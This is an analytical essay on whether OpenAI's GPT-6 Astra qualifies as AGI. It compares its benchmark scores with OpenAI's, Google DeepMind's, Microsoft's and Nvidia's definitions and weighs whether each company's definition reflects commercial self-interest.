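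Two days later Brockman ended a press briefing on Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that Brockman had once expected AGI to arrive in one big moment and now thought it had come in bits and pieces.

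Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes an account by The New Stack in which Brockman was asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI. He replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he guessed that either the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold".

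Within days, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026). Huang had already announced AGI's arrival once that year, pointing to the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. Legg then told the *Financial Times* that it was premature to declare AGI achieved, Constantin reported on 16 September.

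Neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society, which represents researchers in the field, pointed this out a week after the launch in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Brockman had defined AGI in April as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. If he still had that definition in mind, it would explain why he told reporters that computer use could be considered the start of the AGI era.

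### Astra's scores

Computer use means Astra works through the screen, keyboard and mouse, as a person does, so it can operate programs that have no special connection for AI. In OpenAI's demonstration video, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while booking a tennis court. Test results are better evidence, because a company can choose what a video shows. The table compares Astra with OpenAI's previous best model on four tests, using OpenAI's launch figures.

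| Test | Type of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics problems | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Using desktop software | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use by agents | 53.6% | 59.3% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 18.1% | 41.4% |

Astra's abilities are still uneven. It can solve nearly all of a set of problems that most mathematicians couldn't solve, yet it scores below 50% on AutomationBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, it scored 57.2% with tools, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.0%.

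Astra's OSWorld score of 72.6% includes partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks Astra completed. An agent that completed seven of the ten steps in every task could score about 70% without finishing any of them. The score also covers only the tasks that work without an internet connection.

Five launch results on OpenAI's page also changed after publication, according to a Fortune comparison of archived copies cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score, for example, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Differences of that size matter for deciding which company has the best model but are too small to determine whether Astra is AGI.

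### Two scores on the same games

Brockman highlighted Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded. The benchmark consists of simple turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to explore to work out the rules and the goal, then plan a series of moves. The games require very little prior knowledge, so the benchmark comes closer than most to measuring how well a system learns something new.

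ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results because the foundation ran the model with two kinds of test software, or harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The other harness uses features OpenAI built for its models to keep Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and condense the record when it gets too long. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did.

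| Reasoning effort | Standard software | Software that keeps Astra's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The choice of software made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra did far better with reasoning switched off and its earlier work preserved than with maximum reasoning effort and only its own notes. With the standard software, which keeps only those notes, Astra may press a button early in a game, see that nothing happens, fail to write this down, and press it again 50 turns later.

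Either score could be the fairer one. One argument for the software that keeps Astra's reasoning is that a person playing the game remembers earlier moves without taking notes. That software is also closer to what customers can use, since the same features are available to any developer. But the standard software treats every company's model alike, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it.

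Many reports, including some by The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard software. With that software, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's score.

A near-perfect score also can't be enough to make a system AGI. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that in August, Nvidia surrounded Claude Opus 5 with its own software and completed all 183 levels of the benchmark's public version. The model's usual score was about 30%. If completing the games were enough, the combination of Anthropic's model and Nvidia's software would have been AGI a month before Astra.

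ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, found the median number of moves among those who completed it. With its reasoning preserved, Astra needed fewer moves than the median on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, people can solve every game in the benchmark, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) puts the average tester's score at 48%. Even Astra's lower score is therefore higher than a typical person's, though well below what people can do collectively.

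When ARC Prize launched the benchmark, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI. After testing Astra, it wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, but many human skills, such as calming an angry customer, do not.

### Ten tasks

The AGI Society compared the public evidence on Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing's in 1950, and noted that none is generally accepted. One was a list of ten tasks by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They wrote it to settle what AI could do by the end of 2027, and agreed that succeeding at eight or more tasks would be strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Marcus cited the list in his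 reply to Huang.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game, writing a legal brief without inventing cases, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Three of the ten require work that could win a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, so an AI that passed the other seven would still need one of those three to reach eight.

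Astra has relevant results on some of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the video-game task, although its games are much simpler than commercial ones. OpenAI has also used Astra to put a major proof into checkable form. But nobody has published a score for Astra on all ten tasks. The test is also far too hard to measure ordinary human intelligence, since hardly anyone could pass it.

### The charter definition

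On the available evidence, Astra does not meet OpenAI's charter definition, because it failed even to match a freelancer's work on almost four in five projects in the Remote Labor Index (an automation rate of 20.8%).

That result covers only work on computers, so Astra's share of all work would be smaller. Suppose people do 60% of an economy's paid work on computers and Astra can do 20.8% of that. It could then do about 12.5% of all work. To reach half of all work through computer work alone, it would have to outperform people at 83% of the computer work. The 12.5% is only an illustration, because the projects in the index are not a representative sample of computer work, but the true share would have to be more than four times as large to count as "most".

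Astra comes closer to being "highly autonomous". When instructions are unclear, it can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. OpenAI says that if the user doesn't reply, Astra makes sensible assumptions about minor matters and waits for a decision on important ones. A good employee would do much the same, so a lenient reader could accept this as enough autonomy, though it doesn't show that Astra meets the definition's other requirement, outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

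The launch materials for Astra did not include a score on GDPval, OpenAI's own benchmark. TechRepublic called the omission odd, given how OpenAI defines AGI. A high score would have strengthened the case that Astra is good at separate tasks, though not necessarily at whole jobs.

Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised a different objection. She told Information Age that the charter's wording contains a value judgement, since wages, laws and institutions determine which work counts as economically valuable. She concluded that Astra had not achieved AGI because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. However, the charter's definition, though unclear at its boundaries, is stable enough to exclude a system that fails most of a broad set of paid projects.

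### The five-level scale

OpenAI has not said which level Astra has reached. Astra easily meets the standard for Level 2, the problem-solving ability of a person with a doctorate. It scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctorate-level science questions, and 97.6% on FrontierMath.

Astra also reaches Level 3 as OpenAI's document words it, "systems that can take actions", because it can fill in a form or install a program. Bloomberg's version is harder to meet because it describes systems that work for several days. Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, and three days is about 100 times as long. Small errors can build up over that time, so success on short tasks is weak evidence of success on long ones. The launch results include no test of several days' unattended work, so they don't show whether Astra meets Bloomberg's version.

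There is a reasonable case that Astra has reached Level 4 in mathematics. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, but mathematicians have proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. For more than a decade the best proven distance was 246, until Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240. Astra helped bring it down to 186. It also improved part of a result on unusually large gaps between primes that had stood for more than 80 years. These results are new, so Astra clearly can "aid in invention", in the words of OpenAI's document. It is much less certain whether Astra can innovate in other fields.

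Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a more famous result, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids move. This result does not count towards Astra's level. As the AGI Society pointed out, a more capable internal model produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. A company's systems may together do more than any one of them can, but Brockman and Huang were talking about Astra.

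Nothing in the launch results suggests that Astra can do the work of a whole organisation, so it has not reached Level 5. It is at Level 3 on the loose wording, with some Level 4 abilities. The scale can't show whether Astra is AGI, because OpenAI never decided which level counts as AGI.

### The levels of AGI

On Google DeepMind's grid, Astra is at least an Emerging AGI, as ChatGPT was in 2023. It is less clear whether Astra is a Competent AGI, which would have to match the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks.

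Astra's results on short tasks strongly support rating it Competent. Very few professional mathematicians could match its FrontierMath score. Its ARC-AGI-3 results also support the rating, because the benchmark tests the ability to learn new skills, which Morris and colleagues considered essential to generality. Nobody has practised these games, so members of the public are a fair comparison group, and Astra used fewer moves than the median player on nearly every level. That puts it above the 50th percentile, but the figures don't show whether it reached the 90th, the threshold for Expert at this task.

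On longer tasks like the Remote Labor Index projects, however, Astra is probably well below the median. Two equally skilled freelancers doing the same project would each be expected to match or beat the other at least half the time, but Astra matched the freelancers on about a fifth of the projects.

Astra's level therefore depends on the mix of short questions and whole projects in an evaluator's list of tasks. Morris and colleagues wanted tasks that people value in real life, which favours projects. Astra is best classed as an Emerging AGI, though it could plausibly be classed as Competent. To settle which level fits, someone would have to run the study that Burnell and colleagues proposed and compare Astra with a large sample of people in all ten faculties. ARC-AGI-3 includes that kind of comparison, but it covers only part of learning, reasoning and planning.

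### Hassabis's standard

Astra fails the all-capabilities standard because one missing ability is enough to fail. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would "eat [his] hat" if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This is a prediction, but the DeepMind Institute's directors made a similar point about current systems in general two weeks after the launch.

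The most important disagreement is over learning. Hassabis wants an AGI to learn continually, but Astra's weights don't change as people use it. In Codex it can instead keep notes on a long job and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that a system needs to be able to learn from its users and adapt to them, and that it is a detail whether it stores memories in its weights or in a "scratchpad". He was surprised by how much written notes had helped the models.

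Brockman's argument fits the principle that AGI should depend on what a system can do, not how it does it. ARC-AGI-3 gives him some support, since Astra learned almost every game without any change to its weights. But it needed software that preserved its reasoning, and its score fell by more than a third when it had only its own notes. The games are also short compared with a career. A nurse uses what she learned from patients years ago without looking it up, and none of Astra's launch scores measures anything similar.

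Astra also hasn't shown the originality that Hassabis asks for. Its work on prime numbers answered questions that mathematicians had asked long before. The Einstein test would measure this originality, but nobody can run it on Astra because Astra has learned from modern texts.

Legg's minimal AGI is a more realistic target because it requires only what people can typically do. Astra does better than a typical person on ARC-AGI-3, even with the standard software. But neither Legg nor Brockman can prove whether Astra has reached minimal AGI without a comparison across all ten faculties.

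### Nadella's test

Astra fails the growth test. The world economy is growing at a rate far below 10%. Even the US rate was only 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, and Astra contributed almost nothing to it, because the model came out in the last month of that quarter and OpenAI at first released it to only a limited set of organisations.

It would be unfair to expect any model, however capable, to produce economic growth within weeks, but investors' expectations could change much sooner. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports economists' view that if AI were about to cause explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should reflect it. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and companies want to borrow more to build. Both push interest rates up.

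A simple version of a standard economic model shows the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + growth in consumption × a factor for how much people prefer steady consumption

If impatience is 1% and the factor is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, while expected growth of 10% gives 11%. Investors who believed that Astra would soon meet Nadella's test should therefore have demanded much higher returns on long-term loans, but according to Roytburg's headline, the market "doesn't care".

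Interest rates are only indirect evidence. Government borrowing or a war can also move them. Investors may be wrong, or they may believe that AGI has arrived but expect companies to take 20 years to adopt it, as Nadella does. An estimate of how fast the economy would grow without Astra is missing.

### The verdicts, and the models of November

The table collects the verdicts on Astra and shows how much the stronger models released in November 2026 change them.

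| Standard | Is Astra AGI? | Deciding fact | Missing measurement | Change by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charter definition | No | It matched freelancers on 20.8% of projects | GDPval, and a test that covers the whole economy | Still no, but much closer on computer work |
| Five-level scale | Undecided; about Level 3 | OpenAI never said which level is AGI | A test of several days' unattended work | None |
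| Levels of AGI | Emerging AGI; Competent is plausible | Excellent on short tasks, weak on whole projects | Percentiles against people in all ten faculties | A stronger case for Competent |
| All-capabilities standard | No | No continual learning of the human kind, and no original theory | A full search for flaws; nobody can run the Einstein test on it | None |
| Growth test | No | World growth is far below 10% | Growth without the model | None |

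The result under the charter definition is the most likely to change soon. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the Remote Labor Index projects, about twice Astra's share. If people do 60% of all work on computers, that would raise AI's share of all work from 12.5% to about 25%. A model that completed most of the projects could meet a version of the definition limited to remote work, but it would still be far from doing most of the work in the economy.

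The same improvement strengthens the case for Competent AGI, because Astra's results on whole projects were the main evidence against giving it that rating. A score of 41.3% is much closer to what one would expect of a median freelancer. An evaluator whose list included both short tasks and projects could now reasonably rate Fable 5.2 as Competent AGI, although nobody has yet compared it with people across all ten faculties.

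ARC-AGI-3 has become much less useful for telling the leading models apart. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Fable 5.2. An earlier Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 97.46% on 13 October. Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that month that AGI was still two to three years away.

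## Whether each definition serves its company

Critics of the AI industry often suspect that each company defines AGI to suit its own business. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender write that definitions of AGI vary "in ways that primarily suit the economic arrangements" of the people and organisations trying to build it.

The accusation combines three claims:

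1. The company gains or loses money depending on what counts as AGI.
2. Its definition gives the more profitable answer.
3. Its leaders chose that definition, or have kept it, because it is profitable.

A company can have an interest in how AGI is defined, and its definition can suit its business, without self-interest being the reason it chose that definition. Similarly, an umbrella seller who forecasts rain stands to benefit from the forecast, but may still have based it on an honest reading of the weather map.

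A close fit between a company's definition and its business is weak evidence that the company chose the definition out of self-interest, because people build companies around what they already believe. 吴绛枫 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("What would it take for AGI to have really arrived?"), notes how closely OpenAI's economic definition matches its products, from reasoning models to the coding agent Codex. But 吴绛枫 also argues that a definition influences which products a company builds, in which case the business grew to fit the definition.

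An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 companies define AGI, and 20 of them choose their definition for commercial reasons.

| | Chose for commercial reasons | Chose for other reasons |
|---|---|---|
| All companies | 20 | 80 |
| Definition suits the company | 18 | 40 |
| Definition suits the company and changes when its interest changes | 9 | 2 |

Of the 58 companies whose definitions suit them, only 18 (31%) had a commercial motive. Of the 11 that also changed their definition when their interest changed, nine (82%) had one. Such a change is therefore much better evidence of a commercial motive than a definition that merely suits the company.

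Timing also matters, because a company can't have adopted a definition to serve an interest it acquired later. If a chief executive says something about AGI that loses the company money or publicity, he probably believes it.

Some of Hanna and Bender's examples are stronger than others. The strongest is the $100 billion profit threshold in the OpenAI–Microsoft contract, which the companies wrote to settle who would get what. They also quote the definition in OpenAI's charter, but this shows only that the definition suits the company, not that the company chose it for that reason. They cite Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who said he had no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI. The lack of a definition can't favour anyone, though vagueness may. Their last example is Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, who led colleagues in chants of "Feel the AGI!" That looks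 more like sincere belief than calculation, and Hanna and Bender say that some definitions serve the mystique of a group of believers instead of a business.

They argue that promises of AGI attract public money and weaken regulation, and they cite a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had just passed (the Senate later removed it). This political argument doesn't depend on motive. A legislator who votes for such a ban because AGI is supposedly near has made the same mistake whether the company's chief executive was lying or wrong.

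### Disagreement without a product

People with no AI to sell also disagree about how to define AGI, so commercial interest isn't needed to explain why definitions differ. Gubrud, Chalmers and many expert surveys use standards that differ from one another about as much as OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's do.

The definitions also have different purposes, so they can differ without any company being dishonest. OpenAI wrote its charter partly to say when it would stop competing with a rival. Google DeepMind's researchers wanted a scale for comparing systems. Nadella was answering a question about what so much AI would be used for if Microsoft's AI revenue rose tenfold.

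Their different purposes explain why Nadella would talk about growth and Morris and colleagues about percentiles, even if all of them were sincere. But Nadella's purpose was partly commercial, so the difference in purpose doesn't clear every company of self-interest.

### OpenAI

OpenAI sells AI that does paid work, so a definition based on paid work measures intelligence by what the company's product does. Such a definition is also easy for customers to understand. An accountancy firm, for example, knows what a bookkeeper costs but has little use for a machine that could have discovered relativity.

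OpenAI can't have written the charter's definition for the Microsoft contract, because it published the charter more than a year before Microsoft invested, when it was a non-profit with no commercial product. But OpenAI already had commercial concerns. Its founders had discussed creating a for-profit company in 2017, and OpenAI predicted in the charter that it would need substantial resources.

OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity also gives it a good reason to define AGI in economic terms. Most people get their income from work, so if machines did most work better than people, someone would have to find another way to share the proceeds.

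Brockman's statements are the best evidence that OpenAI's standard for AGI has changed along with its interests. In 2019 he described an AGI that would master more fields than any one human, at the level of a world expert. In April 2026 he described an uneven system that could do almost any intellectual task on a computer. By September, after the AGI clause had ended, he believed OpenAI had reached AGI.

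The clause might have kept OpenAI's president quiet, because while it was in force, Microsoft's lawyers could have quoted a casual remark of his in a dispute over an AGI declaration. After April, such a remark carried no legal risk.

But the clause doesn't explain everything. Declaring AGI would have given OpenAI certain rights, so the contract gave it a reason to claim AGI early as well as a reason to be careful. In December 2025, four months before the clause ended, Altman suggested that AGI had gone "whooshing by". OpenAI's models also improved greatly during 2026, which could have changed an honest person's mind.

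The end of the clause removed one of OpenAI's commercial interests in AGI, but another was growing by the time Brockman spoke. In a June interview, *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), Nadella said that OpenAI had filed its S-1, the document a company submits before selling shares to the public in the United States. Investors may pay more for those shares if they think AGI has arrived or soon will. A book review in The Critic describes the boom in AI shares as a bubble that rests on two assumptions, one being that AGI is near.

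Siegler thinks Brockman was treating "AGI" as a marketing term and saw no disadvantage in using it. But Siegler himself points out that the quotation would be in every headline and that the claim would do nothing to calm the public backlash against AI.

The charter definition was of little help to Brockman. Astra falls far short of it, and he didn't say that Astra outperformed humans at most economically valuable work. He called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to the account that Siegler quotes. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, a claim that is hard to disprove because it is about a feeling.

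So OpenAI benefited more from the vagueness of the term than from its official definition. It could have made the term clearer by publishing the paper on its five levels or by saying which level counts as AGI, but it has done neither. OpenAI denies that it held the paper back because of Microsoft. Its website describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", which is vaguer than the definition in its charter.

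Altman has sometimes spoken against OpenAI's interests. Just after launching GPT-5, he said it was not AGI, when a bolder claim would have attracted more attention. According to 吴绛枫, he also came close to calling AGI an irrelevant marketing term shortly before the Astra launch, which undercut the slogan OpenAI's president was about to use. The two men were probably not coordinating their statements.

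### Microsoft

Microsoft had two commercial reasons to prefer a growth test. Until April 2026, it stood to lose rights when OpenAI reached AGI, so a distant milestone was better for it. It also sells computing and software to other companies, so it earns more as they adopt AI. Widespread adoption would produce the economic growth that the test measures.

Nadella's test matched Microsoft's interests very closely when he set it out in February 2025. At the time, OpenAI's board could declare AGI, though the profit threshold may have limited that power. Such a declaration would have been the kind of self-awarded milestone that Nadella dismissed, and it could have ended Microsoft's access to later models.

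Nadella's test had no force in the contract, however. If OpenAI had declared AGI in 2025, Microsoft could not have overturned the declaration by showing that the world economy was growing at 3%, and could at most have made it look foolish.

Microsoft's two interests can be separated now that the AGI clause has ended. If Nadella had used his test mainly because of the clause, he would have had less reason to repeat it after April 2026. He also had new reasons to praise OpenAI's models. eWEEK's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* (2026) reports that, two days after the companies announced the change, he told investors that Microsoft had access to those models through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it".

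Nadella kept the test in the June interview for the *New York Times* podcast Hard Fork, saying that if companies boasted about their models while the economy grew at 2%, "this is not going to end well". The published summary of the interview gives his benchmark for AGI as 10% growth, provided companies get as much value from each extra token as it costs them. Sina's *微软纳德拉：AGI非终点，无脑烧钱撑不起AI未来* (2026) ("Microsoft's Nadella: AGI is not the end point, and mindless spending can't sustain AI's future") reports that he also criticised the industry for using AI for its own sake and said nobody should use the most advanced models on problems that don't need them.

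Suppose sorting an employee's email saves $1 worth of time a day. An advanced model that does this for $2 a day loses the company money, while a small model that does it for five cents a day saves it money. Both would count as AI adoption, but only the small model would help the economy grow.

Nadella developed this idea in his December essay. Constantin says Nadella borrowed from the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1961 that each further search for information brings a smaller return. One of Nadella's examples is a "decision engine", a small program that chooses from a fixed set of options in milliseconds and can decide whether a task needs a large model.

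This advice could reduce what customers spend on each task, so it isn't obviously good for a company that sells computing. But Microsoft also sells tools for choosing between models, and customers who get better value may use AI for many more tasks. In June it had just released its own MAI models, built from the ground up, so it had less reason to want every contract to go to the most advanced model.

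Nadella openly connects his views to Microsoft's business. He told Hard Fork that he always asks "why does the world need Microsoft?" He answered that AI can't transform the economy if it is confined to one model or three firms, and that Microsoft should provide a base model that each company can adapt with its own data or replace with another. Compton (2026) reports in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* that Nadella called again in September for broader access to AI and more control for the companies that use it.

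His fear of an AI monopoly is both political and commercial. According to an account on Slashdot, a reporter asked him in November about Anthropic's new office products, which compete with Microsoft's. He replied that a single dominant model could become a healthcare company, a financial company or even the government. He warned the reporter that "you are also going to somehow be some affiliate of Anthropic". Such a monopoly would harm almost everyone, but Microsoft would be among the first companies to suffer.

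Nadella has become more accepting of AGI vocabulary since the clause ended. In November he called himself "AGI-pilled", and Quasim (2026), in *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, reports that he also defended "superintelligence" as a name for AI. The contract might have made him cautious about such words, but the evidence for this is weak, because in March 2025, while the clause was still in force, he gave Madrona's audience a formula for when AGI would arrive.

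He has been more consistent about the test itself. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and sells Astra to its customers, so it could have profited from Brockman's claim. Instead, when it announced that it was offering the model, it wrote about how well AI can work "for and with you".

Some of Nadella's statements work against Microsoft's interests. He has warned that the AI boom may end badly, which does nothing to help a company that has spent heavily on data centres. In September he also called the AI industry "way too self-obsessed" and said that ordinary people wanted to see benefits, according to *Microsoft's CEO admits the AI industry is self-obsessed* (Endicott, 2026). Endicott complained that Microsoft's own AI executives weren't listening and kept talking about science-fiction futures.

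### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's stake in how AGI is defined has changed. For years DeepMind was a research laboratory that lost money inside a very profitable company. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article by Hodson based on interviews with 25 people, reports that it lost £282 million in 2017. It spent £200 million on staff and billed other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services. Hodson describes good publicity, such as AlphaGo's victory, as one of DeepMind's sources of power over its parent company. A definition of AGI that rewards great discoveries suits a laboratory in this position, because it produces discoveries more reliably than revenue.

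In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined organisation now builds Gemini, which competes with OpenAI's models. A high standard for AGI now has a different use, since it gives Google grounds to dispute a rival's claim to have reached AGI. Hassabis gave his strict definition in January 2026 when asked about Altman's suggestion that AGI had already been reached. Google also has the money to wait, whereas a start-up that needs new investors every year would find it harder to tell them that its product must match Einstein before it counts as AGI.

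But the main ideas are older than these interests. Legg suggested the term "AGI" to Goertzel more than a decade before Google bought DeepMind in 2014. In 2007 he and Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which already combines generality with performance. In 2011 he wrote on his blog that he expected human-level AI around 2028, the year he still gives. The exact wording of "minimal AGI" is harder to date.

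Hassabis has also long used the brain as his guide. He earned a doctorate in neuroscience before he founded DeepMind, and in a 2010 talk in San Francisco, "A Systems Neuroscience Approach to Building AGI", he argued that AI researchers should copy the general methods by which the brain processes information. That argument was about how to build AGI, and it doesn't imply that a system must have every ability of the brain to qualify as AGI. The public record of his stricter standard is much more recent.

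A long-held belief can still be useful in business. According to Hodson, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to that conference to get a minute with Peter Thiel, the investor who funded it and a strong believer in AGI. Thiel later provided £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind raised.

Hassabis has not always put Alphabet's revenue first. bdnews24 (2025) reports, citing unnamed insiders, that he turned down a joint venture with OpenAI in about 2019 and gave low priority to a financial trading project that had included talks with the investment company BlackRock. These decisions make it less likely that he chose his definition to increase Alphabet's profits. But the same report describes a Nobel Prize as one of the goals he deliberately pursued for DeepMind, which would give him a personal reason to rank scientific discovery above office work.

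Hassabis has also applied his standard to Google's own models. When Gemini 4 Argon came close to Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score in October 2026, he could have announced that Google had reached AGI too, but he still said it was years away. If he had designed his definition only to deny rivals a victory, he would probably have relaxed it then.

His forecast that AGI is two to three years away is more useful to Google than his high standard for what counts as AGI. Investors who think AGI is close may value Alphabet's shares more highly, and the forecast encourages them without any claim about today's models. Critics of his definition might do better to examine the forecast.

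Google DeepMind's leaders also disagree with one another. Legg's minimal AGI is much easier to reach than Hassabis's standard, and Google's 2025 blog post required human-level ability at only "most" cognitive tasks. If the company had chosen its definition for commercial reasons, its leaders would presumably all use the same one.

### The 2014 agreement

DeepMind once had a contract in which AGI mattered as much as it did in Microsoft's. Hodson reports that DeepMind and Google signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" in the year before the acquisition. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any core AGI technology DeepMind created. Senior London barristers drafted the agreement, and Hodson's source said it gave DeepMind solid legal grounds to keep control.

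This account depends on one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Another unnamed source told Hodson that all three founders (Hassabis, Legg and Mustafa Suleyman) sat on the board, whose membership was secret. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement but said ethical oversight had been a priority from the beginning.

If the account is right, the founders had an interest in a low standard for AGI. The sooner DeepMind's technology counted as AGI, the sooner control of it would have passed from Google to a board that included them. Under Hassabis's present standard, Google could have used and sold very powerful systems for years before the board gained any authority over them. Hodson doesn't report how the agreement defined AGI or who would have decided whether it had been achieved, so the founders may have negotiated broader wording to avoid this problem.

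DeepMind later lost its independence. In November 2018 Google announced that DeepMind's health team would join a new Google health division, and the team's independent review panel closed. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that DeepMind's founders had spent years seeking a separate legal structure, partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain in 2023. Suleyman now runs Microsoft's AI division.

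There is no public evidence that the Ethics Board ever used its authority over AGI, and it is unclear whether the agreement survived the merger. If the agreement ended then, Hassabis lost a reason to want a low standard for AGI before he made his strict public statements. That timing is consistent with a commercial motive, but equally consistent with his scientific background.

### A chip seller's definition

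Nvidia is a useful comparison because its interest is simple, since it sells the chips that companies use to train AI. According to 吴绛枫, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent in September 2025. OpenAI would install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. 吴绛枫 notes that the plan was not final and might have changed.

Huang's statements about AGI have supported the same conclusion at every stage. In 2024 he said AI might reach AGI within five years, if AGI meant passing almost any test designed for humans. In March 2026 he said he thought AGI had been achieved, and in September he announced its arrival again while describing the Nvidia system that had trained Astra and the company's next chips. 吴绛枫 took his message to be that large amounts of computing had produced a leap in intelligence, so customers should buy more.

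Almost any statement about AGI can serve a company that sells chips. If AGI is here, the company can credit its chips, and if AGI is five years away, it can say that customers need more chips to get there. That Huang's statements suit Nvidia's interests is therefore almost no evidence of his motive.

His changing reasons are more telling, from exams in 2024 to the popularity of agents in March 2026 and a new model in September. Astra's scores on difficult tests might satisfy his 2024 definition, so he may have believed that his forecast had come true early. But he didn't say so, and he has never committed to a definition under which he might have to tell customers that AGI had not arrived.

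### How strong each case is

| Company | Interest | Fit | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strong, first from the contract and now from customers and investors | Partial: paid work suits its products, but Astra fails the charter definition | Weak for choosing the charter definition, moderate for leaving AGI vague since |
| Microsoft | Strong; the contractual part ended in April 2026 | Strong | Weak for the clause as the main reason, moderate for its business in AI adoption |
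| Google DeepMind | Moderate | Partial: a high standard blocks rivals' claims and Google's own | Weak for Legg, weak to moderate for Hassabis |
| Nvidia, for comparison | Strong | Strong, but almost unavoidable | Moderate |

OpenAI's rating would rise if internal documents confirmed that it withheld the five-level paper to keep its options open with Microsoft. The contract's $100 billion threshold clearly had a commercial motive, but OpenAI and Microsoft share responsibility for it, and neither company presented it to the public as an account of intelligence.

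Microsoft's definition is the hardest to judge. Nadella kept using his test after the clause ended, which is good evidence that he was not just protecting a licence. But his remaining interest and his stated belief both favour widespread adoption, so his statements so far don't show which one motivates him. Stronger evidence of his sincerity would be if he still called 10% growth a success when most of the gains from AI had gone to companies that did not use Microsoft's products.

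The accusation that these definitions serve their companies is weakest against Legg, who held his main ideas before he had a company to protect. Whether Hassabis's standard serves Google will be easier to judge when a Google model is the first to come close to meeting it.
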